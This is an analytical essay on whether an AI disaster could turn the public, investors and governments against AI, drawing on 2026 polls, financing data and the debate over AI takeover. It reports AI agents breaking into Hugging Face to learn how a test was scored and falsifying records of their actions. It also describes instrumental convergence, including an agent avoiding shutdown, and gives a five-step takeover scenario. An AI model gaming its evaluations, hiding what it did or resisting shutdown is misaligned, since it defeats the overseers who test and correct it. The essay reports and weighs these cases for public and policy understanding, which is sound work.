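Mitchell reports that in Pew's polls, the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) describes the same combination of record use and mostly negative views. Those figures came out before the break-in, so they can't show how people reacted to it.

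Gallup's surveys of American workers do cover the period afterwards. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, up from 45% a year earlier. Daily use rose from 10% to 16%. Census Bureau surveys show that about a quarter of American businesses use AI, and Fortune reported in December that use at work was still rising gradually.

Many companies have yet to gain much from AI. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 37% said AI had affected their operating profit at all, the same share as before. The other 63% could probably give AI up without much difficulty, so widespread use doesn't always mean dependence.

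OpenAI's revenue is a more direct measure of whether the break-in drove its customers away. The Next Web reported that the company took in $10 billion from July to September 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

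If both figures are right, revenue was still climbing in September. A rate of $50 billion a year equals $12.5 billion a quarter, well above the $10 billion for the quarter as a whole. Customers shocked by the July announcement would probably have left sooner than October. Distrust could still have contributed to the later pause, but competition is at least as likely a cause, since customers can switch to Anthropic, Google or a cheap Chinese model. Distinguishing between the two would require knowing whether OpenAI's lost sales went to its rivals or disappeared.

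### Why distrust and use can rise together

Some Americans who use AI also worry about it. Pew's figures are that 49% use chatbots and 63% think AI is advancing too quickly. Those shares add up to 112%, so at least 12% of Americans must belong to both groups. That is about a quarter of chatbot users, and the real share is probably much higher.

Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, for example, regularly uses AI to create assignments but is deeply concerned about its effects on children (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Her use of AI is consistent with her concern, because it saves her time today and companies would develop it just as fast if she stopped using it.

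Progress in AI can also increase both use and fear. A program that can do half of someone's job is more useful to that person than one that can do a tenth of it, but also more threatening. *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Americans have become more familiar with AI and more negative about it over the same period. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 worried more about AI than people aged 60 or older, although AP-NORC had earlier found that young adults used it most.

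Workers may use AI only because their employer expects it or because they fear falling behind colleagues who use it. People can also trust AI for one task but not another. Only 21% of adults in the AP-NORC poll had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue in the November elections. Someone who is happy for a chatbot to shorten an email may not want it to explain a ballot measure, where a mistake would be harder to spot.

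### Incidents, jobs, bills and warnings

Even if Americans did become more worried during 2026, the incidents may not have been the reason. OpenAI announced the break-in in July, and the investigators reported on it in late August. In September a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and the heads of the leading companies called for slower development. The YouGov and AP-NORC polls both followed within about two weeks of those calls, so any rise in worry they measured could be a response to the warnings. The break-in may also have made the warnings more convincing.

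Fear for jobs is older and probably more widespread. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the government should make it a high priority to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, though he also mentioned the *Terminator* films. Agents hacking a software company could strengthen the fear of AI escaping human control but would hardly affect the fear for jobs.

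The data centre votes are easier to explain, because voters faced local costs. Someone whose electricity bill has gone up could vote against a data centre without ever having heard of Hugging Face.

A better study would question the same people before and after an incident, and ask whether they had heard of it. If opinion changed only among those who had, the incident would be a likely cause. Even then, the researchers' warnings could explain some of the change, because people who follow AI news would be more likely to have heard those too. The autumn's cyberattacks and computer outages came too late for the September polls to measure their effect.

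### Was any of it a Hindenburg moment?

Nothing in 2026 was a Hindenburg moment. There was no great public disaster, and people, investors and governments did not abandon AI. Use of AI at work went up. OpenAI was reportedly still raising money from private investors two months after the break-in. California asked a court to change how one company operates. Ortutay and Sanders note that President Trump opposed slowing AI development because he feared China would gain an advantage.

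The break-in had some of the features that Slovic found make a hazard frightening. It was new and hard to understand, and the people in charge had lost control. Specialists treated it as a sign of worse to come. But it killed nobody, it happened inside computers, and most people had probably never heard of the victim. The agents were also taking part in a test, so the chatbots on customers' phones kept working as well as before. The Hindenburg fire, by contrast, destroyed the airship that passengers had booked for the return flight.

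The false murder tip was easier to understand, and could have been cruel if the police had passed it on to the victim's family. But it went into a spam folder, and nobody outside Anthropic knew about it until October.

The evidence from 2026 should make people only a little more confident that AI would survive a real disaster. Suppose someone thought public support for AI was equally likely to be fragile or robust, and that incidents like these would cause a clear fall in use 30% of the time if support was fragile and 2% of the time if it was robust. Seeing no such fall should lower their estimate of the chance that support is fragile from 50% to about 42%. These numbers are invented, but the change would be small for any reasonable choice, because even a fragile technology would usually survive a year in which its worst accidents killed nobody.

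## Could AI be abandoned as the airship was?

A disaster could frighten AI's investors and lead to strict laws, but it is very unlikely to make AI disappear as the passenger airship did. In May 1937 one company ended the world's passenger airship service by retiring its only remaining ship, and nobody has that kind of control over AI.

| | Passenger airships, 1937 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | About 2,800 passengers on the Hindenburg in its 1936 season | At least 700 million people a week |
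| Uses | Long-distance travel | Writing, programming, research, driving, customer service and many more |
| Substitutes | Ocean liners and, within two years, aeroplanes | Different for each use, and usually slower |
| Owners | One German company | Large companies in several countries, and anyone with a downloaded model |
| Withdrawal | The owners could park or scrap the ships | Possible for models on a company's servers, but not for downloaded copies |
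| Military demand | Low for large rigid airships | High |
| Shared faults | Both German ships used hydrogen | Many products run on the same few models |

Only the last row clearly supports Wooldridge's comparison. The difference in substitutes probably matters most. Airship passengers moved to something faster, so they had no reason to go back, whereas most people who gave up AI would return to something slower, such as writing their own reports. They could manage, as they did a few years ago, but they would be tempted to use AI again, especially if their competitors had never stopped.

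### Models that nobody can recall

A trained model is a file of numbers, called *weights*, which determine how it responds to text. Most leading developers keep this file on their own servers and let users query the model over the internet, so they can switch it off for everyone at once. Anthropic reportedly took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in 2026 because new White House export controls also affected its foreign staff, according to Ainauten's *Will it take a 'Chernobyl-scale disaster' for us to regulate AI?*, a summary of a Guardian article.

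Other developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer without connecting to the developer. If the model turned out to be dangerous, the developer could remove the weights from its website and publish a safer version, but it could not change the copies people already had. Waymo, by contrast, can correct all its robotaxis because they are connected to the company.

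The Bank of England warns that users can disable or remove the safeguards on downloadable models more easily. So although these models make AI harder to abandon, they also make a disaster more likely.

A ban would still have some effect. Large companies would probably obey it, and the most capable models need expensive chips, which governments can track more easily than files. Without new training, the old copies would become more out of date each year. But a government could never be sure it had found them all, because a copy of a model is much easier to hide than an 800-foot airship.

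### Why armies would keep AI

Armed forces would probably keep AI even if the public turned against it. The US military's Maven Smart System, which uses AI to analyse sensor data, has an estimated 80,000 users, according to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. AI that interprets images reportedly made targeting ten times faster, and language models then made it another five times faster. A country whose rival had such a system would be reluctant to give up its own.

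Military demand would not necessarily save the civilian AI industry. The US Navy's continued use of blimps did not bring back passenger airship flights across the ocean.

### How a disaster could cut off the money

The best argument for Wooldridge's comparison is that AI's growth depends on investors continuing to provide huge sums of money. Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion of cash in the quarter that ended in September 2026, but the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, as Moltzen (2026) reports in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*. Some of that spending presumably went on warehouses rather than AI. Alphabet also spent more than it brought in.

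Borrowing covers much of the gap. According to US Federal Reserve figures in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026), companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing in 2026 by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Other estimates for 2026 are lower because they count different kinds of debt.

Seven large technology companies have also made more than $3 trillion of commitments that do not yet count as debt. Over $1 trillion of this is for leases that have not started. The rest includes contracts to pay for something whether or not the company uses it, and guarantees to cover losses if leased property is worth less than expected. The Federal Reserve cautions that these sums are not directly comparable with debt, because they are not adjusted for how far off the payments are.

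Spending on AI infrastructure is still rising. *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports on research by the credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings into how six large companies are paying for it.

A disaster could stop this expansion even if it put off no users. Suppose a developer wants to borrow $8 billion for a data centre that would earn $700 million a year in rent after running costs. If a disaster makes lenders fear stricter laws, they will ask for a higher interest rate, and at any rate above 8.75% the annual interest on the full loan would exceed those earnings.

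| Interest rate | Interest per year | Developer's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | $480 million | $220 million |
| 8% | $640 million | $60 million |
| 10% | $800 million | −$100 million |

At 10% the developer would not build, even though people would use AI as much as before. The owners of existing data centres would be affected later, when their loans came due and they had to borrow again.

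Losses could then spread, because many of these companies are one another's investors, suppliers and customers. For example, a chip maker might invest in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chip maker's chips. If the AI company lost its customers, the chip maker would lose both the orders and the value of its stake. The Bank of England calls AI financing "complex, circular and opaque". Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said the opacity could make a sell-off worse, because it is "hard to know where risk resides".

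Investors are already nervous about AI. In September and October, the Federal Reserve asked 23 people at banks, funds and advisory firms about risks to the financial system, and 87% named AI, up from 50% in May. In one week of November, companies on the Nasdaq, an American stock exchange with many technology firms, lost more than $4 trillion in value. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that prices partly recovered and that AI companies' shares had been swinging wildly for weeks. Investors reacted this way without a great disaster, so they might react much more strongly to one.

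But people can keep using a technology after investors abandon it. The Federal Reserve compares the AI boom with the rush to build broadband networks around 2000, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). Many telecoms companies went bankrupt when that boom ended, yet internet use kept growing, partly over the cables they had laid. An AI crash might leave less behind, because chips go out of date much faster than cables.

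The wider economy could suffer too. According to Fortune (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, which coordinates the world's central banks, says the AI boom resembles earlier investment booms that ended in recession. If millions of people lost their jobs in an AI crash, some might blame the technology for the job losses rather than for the original accident.

### One model behind many products

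Wooldridge's comparison is also supported by the fact that a few companies supply models to the rest of the industry. A bank's customer-service agent and a hospital's note-taking program may have different names but run on the same model. In the experiments by Longoni and colleagues, distrust stopped spreading when people learned that two algorithms had little in common. The bank's and hospital's products would share a model, so if a fault in it had killed someone, customers could reasonably worry about both.

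A government might then restrict the few companies that make such models. It could, for example, leave existing models in use but require a licence to train a more powerful one, much as American regulators let existing reactors run after Three Mile Island but made new ones harder to build. If each licence took five years to get, AI companies would have trouble justifying their debts, since much of the borrowed money is for computers that only more advanced or more widely used models would need.

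### What people would keep

The strongest objection to the comparison is that people would give up one use of AI, or one supplier, and keep the rest. Suppose everyone uses AI equally for five tasks. After a disaster involving one of them, 80% of people stop using AI for that task and 10% stop using it for each of the other four. Total use falls by 24%. If 50% instead stop using it for each of the other four, total use falls by 56%. So the size of the fall depends more on how far distrust spreads than on how angry people are about the product that failed.

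Total use of AI would hardly fall if customers moved to another supplier. The self-driving car accidents at Cruise and Uber did far more damage to those companies than to Waymo. A rival's product might use the same AI model, but a frightened customer could easily find one that used a different model.

The objection is convincing for users but weaker for investors. Users who gave up AI would have to find another way of doing each task, while investors can sell shares in seconds and lenders can refuse the next loan. A severe disaster would therefore probably affect share prices and interest rates first, and the number of people using AI only later, if at all.

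### Four comparisons and what they predict

The Hindenburg is only one of the disasters to which people compare a future AI accident. Each comparison implies a different outcome.

| Comparison | Expected result | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Hindenburg | People, investors or governments abandon AI | Use falls sharply at companies that had no part in the disaster |
| Chernobyl | Strict regulation, and some countries give AI up | Countries' laws move far apart |
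| Comet | The company at fault repairs its product but loses its lead | Customers move to a rival |
| Warning shot | Governments act before something worse happens | Binding new rules apply to all leading developers |

More than one of these outcomes could happen. After a deadly update to self-driving cars, the manufacturer might lose its lead to a competitor, and a few countries might ban driverless cars altogether.

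The Comet is probably the best guide to what would follow a fault in a single AI product, if investigators can find the cause. A language model's mistake can be much harder to explain than a crack in a fuselage. If a company could not explain why its system had killed people, or show that the fault was gone, regulators would have less reason to trust the repair or similar systems from other companies, and the outcome might be closer to Chernobyl's.

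The Hindenburg seems the least likely precedent for AI to follow. People would abandon AI only if distrust spread across very different uses and competing countries, and lasted even though most substitutes are worse.

### Stuart Russell and the Chernobyl comparison

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote a leading textbook on the subject, often mentions Chernobyl, a comparison he attributes to the head of an AI company, whom he does not name. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* quotes him as saying that this person told him the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster, "[b]ecause that would get governments to regulate".

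Russell explained the reasoning more fully after the break-in at Hugging Face, in an interview that Gardels describes in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*. The company head doubts that governments will step in without a disaster. If they don't step in, a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe could follow. On this view, the smaller disaster is the "best-case scenario" because it might prevent the larger one.

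Wooldridge fears that a disaster would end AI, while the unnamed company head hopes that one would bring it under control. Russell wants governments to act before any disaster by setting acceptable levels for each kind of risk. Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* that, in the same week as Wooldridge's warning, Russell called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let companies gamble with everyone's lives. Russell believes that the heads of the main companies would like to stop racing, but that investors would remove any who stopped alone.

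A disaster might not produce firm rules everywhere. After Chernobyl, Italy gave up nuclear power while France kept building reactors. If countries were similarly divided after an AI disaster, the most dangerous work could continue in whichever country regulated it least.

### Good policy, hasty policy or none

The case for expecting good policy is that governments respond to failures better than they prevent them. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a demonstrated failure lets campaigners ask for a response to something that has happened instead of something that might. More people can then understand the danger and support action.

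*Warning shots for AI existential risk* is much more sceptical. It lists eight conditions. The event must be likely to happen, and early enough for governments to respond. It must be shocking, sudden and unexpected. People must also blame AI and turn against its further development, and a suitable policy must be ready. If each condition had an independent 80% chance, all eight would hold only 17% of the time. The essay sets a high standard because its aim is for governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. Someone who only wanted better testing would count more outcomes as a success.

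A pandemic could fail the test because it might be impossible to prove that AI helped cause it. Scientists still have not settled where COVID-19 came from, and a virus designed with a chatbot's help might look no different from a natural one. A pandemic would also give governments reasons to use more AI, for example to look for treatments.

A cyberattack would have a similar weakness as a parallel to the Hindenburg. In 2021, criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company stopped the pipeline, and drivers queued to fill their tanks. If AI had run the attack, many people would have wanted to restrict AI, but others would have wanted better AI to defend the next pipeline. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that spies had used Claude, it argued that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial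 for defence.

Governments might also respond to the wrong danger. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that any recoverable AI disaster will come from a fairly weak system, so people may take no measures against far more powerful ones. Small incidents can even reassure people. A commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* points out that investigators of industrial accidents often find a series of earlier warnings that staff had learned to ignore because nothing terrible followed immediately.

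The break-in at Hugging Face gives the doubters some support. Two months after OpenAI announced the break-in, the White House accord on AI safety was still voluntary and had no penalties. But nobody died in the break-in, and a deadly incident might have produced stronger measures.

Even if a disaster did move governments to act, they might pass a poor law. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* notes that after a crisis, governments often adopt whatever policy is ready and looks easy. After a robotaxi disaster, for instance, a ban on driverless cars would be popular and simple to write, but it would do nothing about AI agents that can attack computer networks. Lawmakers would do better if experts had already drafted rules for several kinds of accident and investigators had the power to obtain a company's records immediately. Otherwise, lawmakers might act before anyone knew the cause, as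 BOAC did when it resumed Comet flights.

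## Why does Wooldridge worry about this more than about an AI takeover?

Wooldridge expects poorly safeguarded AI products to kill people, but nobody has convinced him that AI could take over. In a *takeover*, AI systems would escape human control and then disempower people or kill them all. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that most people in this debate use *existential risk* to mean human extinction. Wooldridge has doubted this risk since at least 2020, when AI was far less capable.

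### What he has said since 2020

One part of Wooldridge's 2020 book, *The Road to Conscious Machines*, is titled "The Singularity Is Bullshit". The *singularity* is the idea that machines as intelligent as people will make themselves smarter, then use the extra intelligence to make themselves smarter still, until nobody can control them.

In 2023 Wooldridge said that he lost sleep over the war in Ukraine, climate change and populist politics, but not over AI. He told Fox News that existential concerns about AI were "speculative", whereas nuclear war was closer than at any time in 40 years. He did not rule out the danger, but he said that he would need a "genuinely plausible scenario" to take it "really seriously", and that the possibility that AI might be cleverer than people was not enough.

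Wooldridge was more troubled by AI as a boss. It might read employees' emails, comment constantly on their work and perhaps decide whom to fire. Early versions of these tools already existed, and he found them "very, very disturbing". He also feared that AI could work out people's politics from their social media and feed them false stories to change their votes.

That December he told Evans that nobody had to worry about ChatGPT "crawling out of the computer and taking over". He worried more about what the British government called the "Wild West", in which anyone can get a language model with no guardrails and nobody can govern its use. Elections were coming in Britain, the United States and India, and he expected misinformation to be a serious problem. In these examples people use AI to harm other people, so the harm doesn't depend on the AI having aims of its own.

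In Johnathan Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Michael Wooldridge* (2025), Wooldridge called the singularity "deeply implausible". He thought the debate had become "slightly hysterical" after ChatGPT's release but had since calmed down. He traced the idea's appeal to a parent's fear that a child will turn on them, which is also the plot of *Frankenstein*. That may explain why the story is popular, but it isn't evidence that the story is false, since people also tell stories about real dangers such as plagues and wars.

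In February 2026, alongside the Hindenburg warning, Wooldridge called AI systems "just glorified spreadsheets". In May he said a robot takeover was not among his top five worries. The HowTheLightGetsIn festival's speaker page, advertising an event that September, quotes him as saying "We know of no path" from current technology to the singularity, though the quotation is undated and may be older. He doesn't seem to have said publicly whether the Hugging Face break-in in July changed his mind.

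Put together, these remarks make an argument with three premises:

1. Language models are tools with no minds or aims of their own.
2. Nobody knows how to get from these tools to AI that could overpower people.
3. Attention is limited, so worrying about a takeover leaves less of it for harms that are already happening.

If all three are true, it makes sense to worry about badly tested products first. Other researchers dispute each of them.

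### Can a tool have a goal?

A chess program will give up a pawn to save its queen, even though it has no mind. Its programmers designed it only to win, and keeping the queen makes winning more likely.

Swoboda and colleagues describe similar reasoning about advanced AI. Whatever an agent's goal, it is more likely to succeed if it stays switched on and has plenty of resources. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. An agent that has to finish an audit by Friday can't do so if someone shuts it down on Wednesday, so it has a reason to avoid being shut down even if it doesn't fear death.

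The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to argue much as Wooldridge does. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), Gowers recalls a January 2025 conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is among the most pessimistic writers on AI. Gowers's main argument was that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now counts this among the objections that people think of first and that already have well-known replies, though he is still very unsure how big the risk is.

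Nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, but they did so to learn how a test's scoring worked. The company suffered the same break-in whether or not the agents "wanted" anything, so whether AI systems have minds may matter little in practice.

But the agents were still trying to do well on a task that people had set, which is a long way from plotting against humanity. The philosopher Maarten Boudry shares Wooldridge's doubts, and answers the title question of his *What Does AI Want?* (2026) with "nothing much". Peter Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026) reports that Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits thinks the 2026 cases have "generally been security incidents". In July, Anthropic described its models' break-ins mainly as operational failures, but by September it put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning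 and recklessness.

Wooldridge's spreadsheet comparison is reasonable if it means only that chatbots have no minds. That seems to have been his point, since he was objecting to companies that present AI as human. In 2023 he told Fox News that ChatGPT had much more in common with a pocket calculator than with a human mind.

The comparison with a spreadsheet is misleading about how AI behaves. Somebody types each formula into a spreadsheet and anyone can inspect it, whereas nobody writes a language model's rules one by one. A formula also normally gives the same answer every time, while a language model's answer may change from one attempt to the next. If AI behaved like a spreadsheet, its failures would be much easier to predict, and Wooldridge would have less to warn about.

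AI experts disagreed about this well before the 2026 incidents. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 of them. About 37% agreed that future AIs would be tools without their own goals or drives, while 51% expected sufficiently advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Those who saw AI as a tool also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that someone could always turn off a misbehaving system.

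That group knew less about safety research. Among all the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The difference in knowledge doesn't prove the worried experts right, because people who already fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Only about one in ten of the people Field invited took part, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what experts thought.

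### Is there a path to superintelligence?

Many people who fear a takeover expect it to come from *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people. Wooldridge doubts that today's methods lead there. One part of his interview with Bi is headed "Why Foundation Models Won't Lead to AGI", according to the topic list in Bi's *The First 80 years of AI, and What Comes Next*. Foundation models are large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, and AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks.

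Some experts still agreed with Wooldridge in the summer of 2026. On 25 July, OpenAI's Sam Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity". The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) answered that AI could not yet learn "on the run" or make itself smarter.

But AI could speed up its own development without rewriting itself. It could write code and run experiments for the engineers who build the next model, which could then do the same work better. Models that can finish a day's programming on their own can plausibly do much of this work.

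Not knowing a path is also weak evidence that none exists. In 2023 Wooldridge told Evans that language models were like "weird things beamed down to Earth". He said they had suddenly made possible things that had only been matters of philosophical debate three years earlier. If language models surprised one of the field's leading experts, the next advance might too.

Forecasts of superintelligence vary widely. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, told Reed in a June 2026 interview that he expects it in roughly two to three years. Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI can't build it. In Field's survey, published in February 2025, only 27% of experts thought existing methods could produce AI better than the best human scientists at research. They might answer differently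 now that Levent Alpöge and Claude have produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which they did in November 2026.

### The scenario he asked for

Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual account of how a takeover would happen:

1. People give an AI a goal that isn't quite what they want. King Midas made this mistake when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat.
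2. The AI adopts intermediate goals that help with almost anything, such as staying switched on.
3. It improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people.
4. People notice the problem and try to shut it down or change its goal, but it resists.
5. It anticipates what they will do, and they can't regain control.

This is a coherent story, but Wooldridge could fairly reply that it leaves out the most important part, which is what the AI would do to defeat everyone. Gowers cites a paper by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman that tries to be more specific by classifying the ways AI might kill everyone, with example scenarios for each. In the summer of 2026, Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety.

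People misusing AI could also cause a catastrophe, without any superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues describe a 2022 demonstration in which researchers got a drug-design AI to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Similar help with a contagious disease could let a small group kill enormous numbers of people, although killing everyone would be much harder.

This danger is close to the "Wild West" that Wooldridge described in 2023. He therefore disagrees less than his language suggests with people who warn of existential risk. He doubts that AI will turn on its makers, but he has long worried about what people could do with powerful AI and no safeguards.

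### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Wooldridge has complained since 2023 that talk of extinction leaves no room to discuss anything else. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie were among those who made similar arguments that year, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Lazar, Howard and Narayanan thought history suggested that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

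The best direct evidence goes against the complaint, at least for ordinary people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, who showed people accounts of existential risk from AI. The participants became more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about current harms. The AP-NORC poll of September 2026 fits this result, since large majorities wanted the government to give high priority to both keeping AI under human control and protecting workers.

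Governments may be different, because their staff have limited time. An official who spends a day testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon can't spend it on chatbots that flatter vulnerable teenagers. The experiment didn't measure how governments divide their time or money.

Critics also say that talk of extinction feeds hype and attracts investment, which distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that such talk has increased investment. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success both brought in money and made people more worried. More investment could pay for work on both present and future risks.

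The two kinds of risk also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI already does to society and politics could make other existential risks worse. If AI-made falsehoods reduced trust in governments, for example, people might ignore official advice in a pandemic. Some safety work helps with both. A reliable way to make an agent stop when told to would help prevent a takeover and could also protect a company's database.

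The likelier disaster doesn't necessarily deserve more attention, even if attention is limited. As Wooldridge explained to Bi, people who worry about extinction multiply a low probability by an enormous loss. For example, Gowers says that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average.

If a Hindenburg-style disaster had a 90% chance of happening and would kill 1,000 people, preventing it would save 900 lives on average. Reducing the chance of human extinction by one in nine million would save about as many, even without counting people not yet born.

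This arithmetic is a reason for suspicion as well as worry, because it makes almost any story that ends in extinction seem more urgent than an ordinary danger, and nobody can measure a one-in-nine-million change in such a risk. By contrast, engineers can check whether releasing an update in stages catches more faults. Wooldridge's priorities are easy to defend if the chance of a takeover is tiny or nobody can do much about it, but much harder if the chance is anywhere near 10% and research could reduce it.

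### Hinton, Bengio, Coxon and Hubinger

Some people who know AI well do think the chance is that high. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He told Wired that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in had helped spur him to speak out, but that the problem was broader.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon but stayed at the company. *Alignment* is the work of making AI's behaviour match what people want. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. The Center for AI Safety reported that he judged current models low-risk, so he mainly fears what companies will build next.

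Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. In August 2026 IBTimes UK's *'We Can't Outthink Them'* (2026) reported his warning that advanced AI was creating "new kinds of beings" whose goals might become harder to predict, a view far from Wooldridge's description of AI as a glorified spreadsheet.

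Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, began warning of extinction in May 2023, the same month as Hinton, according to *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on why AI labs are playing dice*. In October 2026 he urged staff who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. Bengio also studies the harms Wooldridge worries about. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers unreliable agents, weak safeguards and emotional dependence on chatbots.

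Nobody can test these estimates against past cases. Field mentions that one researcher, Roman Yampolskiy, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while another, Yann LeCun, thinks it is effectively zero. When experts disagree this much, a figure of 10% is a personal judgement rather than a measurement, and so is Wooldridge's view that a takeover is "deeply implausible".

### The case against trusting the insiders

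The science writer Philip Ball thinks the public has been too quick to believe such warnings. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), he argues that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else. He says technology companies cultivate a myth of brilliant men whose inventions most people can't understand, and that the supposed danger of AI adds to the myth. Ball is dismayed that journalists assume the people who make the technology must know best.

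He is right that knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on the future of humanity. But a warning can be true even if it flatters the industry. Coxon gave up his job, and Hinton gave his most prominent warnings after leaving Google. Ball's argument is a good reason to examine the insiders' claims more carefully, but it can't show that a takeover is unlikely.

Two of Wooldridge's Oxford colleagues, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), argue in *Expert Comment* that if AI companies warn of existential risks from their own technology, the public should demand more from them than promises of economic growth. They don't address whether the companies are right, and someone could support the demand whether they thought the companies were honest, mistaken or boasting.

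### Does the Hindenburg warning depend on his doubts?

People who expect a takeover and people who don't can both accept the Hindenburg warning. Its four steps are about hasty companies, unpredictable failures, wide use and lost confidence, and none of them depends on whether AI has a mind. A faulty update to self-driving cars could kill passengers whether or not superintelligence is possible. Newport is at least as sceptical about superintelligence as Wooldridge, but thinks companies can do harm by pursuing it. Stuart Russell fears that people will lose control of AI, and he also takes the possibility of a Chernobyl-scale disaster seriously.

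Wooldridge and people who worry about an AI takeover might disagree about how bad a Hindenburg moment would be. Wooldridge would presumably see it as a great loss if people abandoned AI. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone might be relieved if a smaller disaster stopped companies from developing it.

Wooldridge's view of AI as a mere tool matters more for the remedy. Longer testing is a good remedy for a faulty tool, but less reliable if an agent can cheat on the test or hide what it did. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their actions. They didn't need minds to do this, so Wooldridge could accept the evidence without changing his view of chatbots. But he would have to add a fourth disaster to his list, in which an agent does serious damage while pursuing something its owner never asked for.
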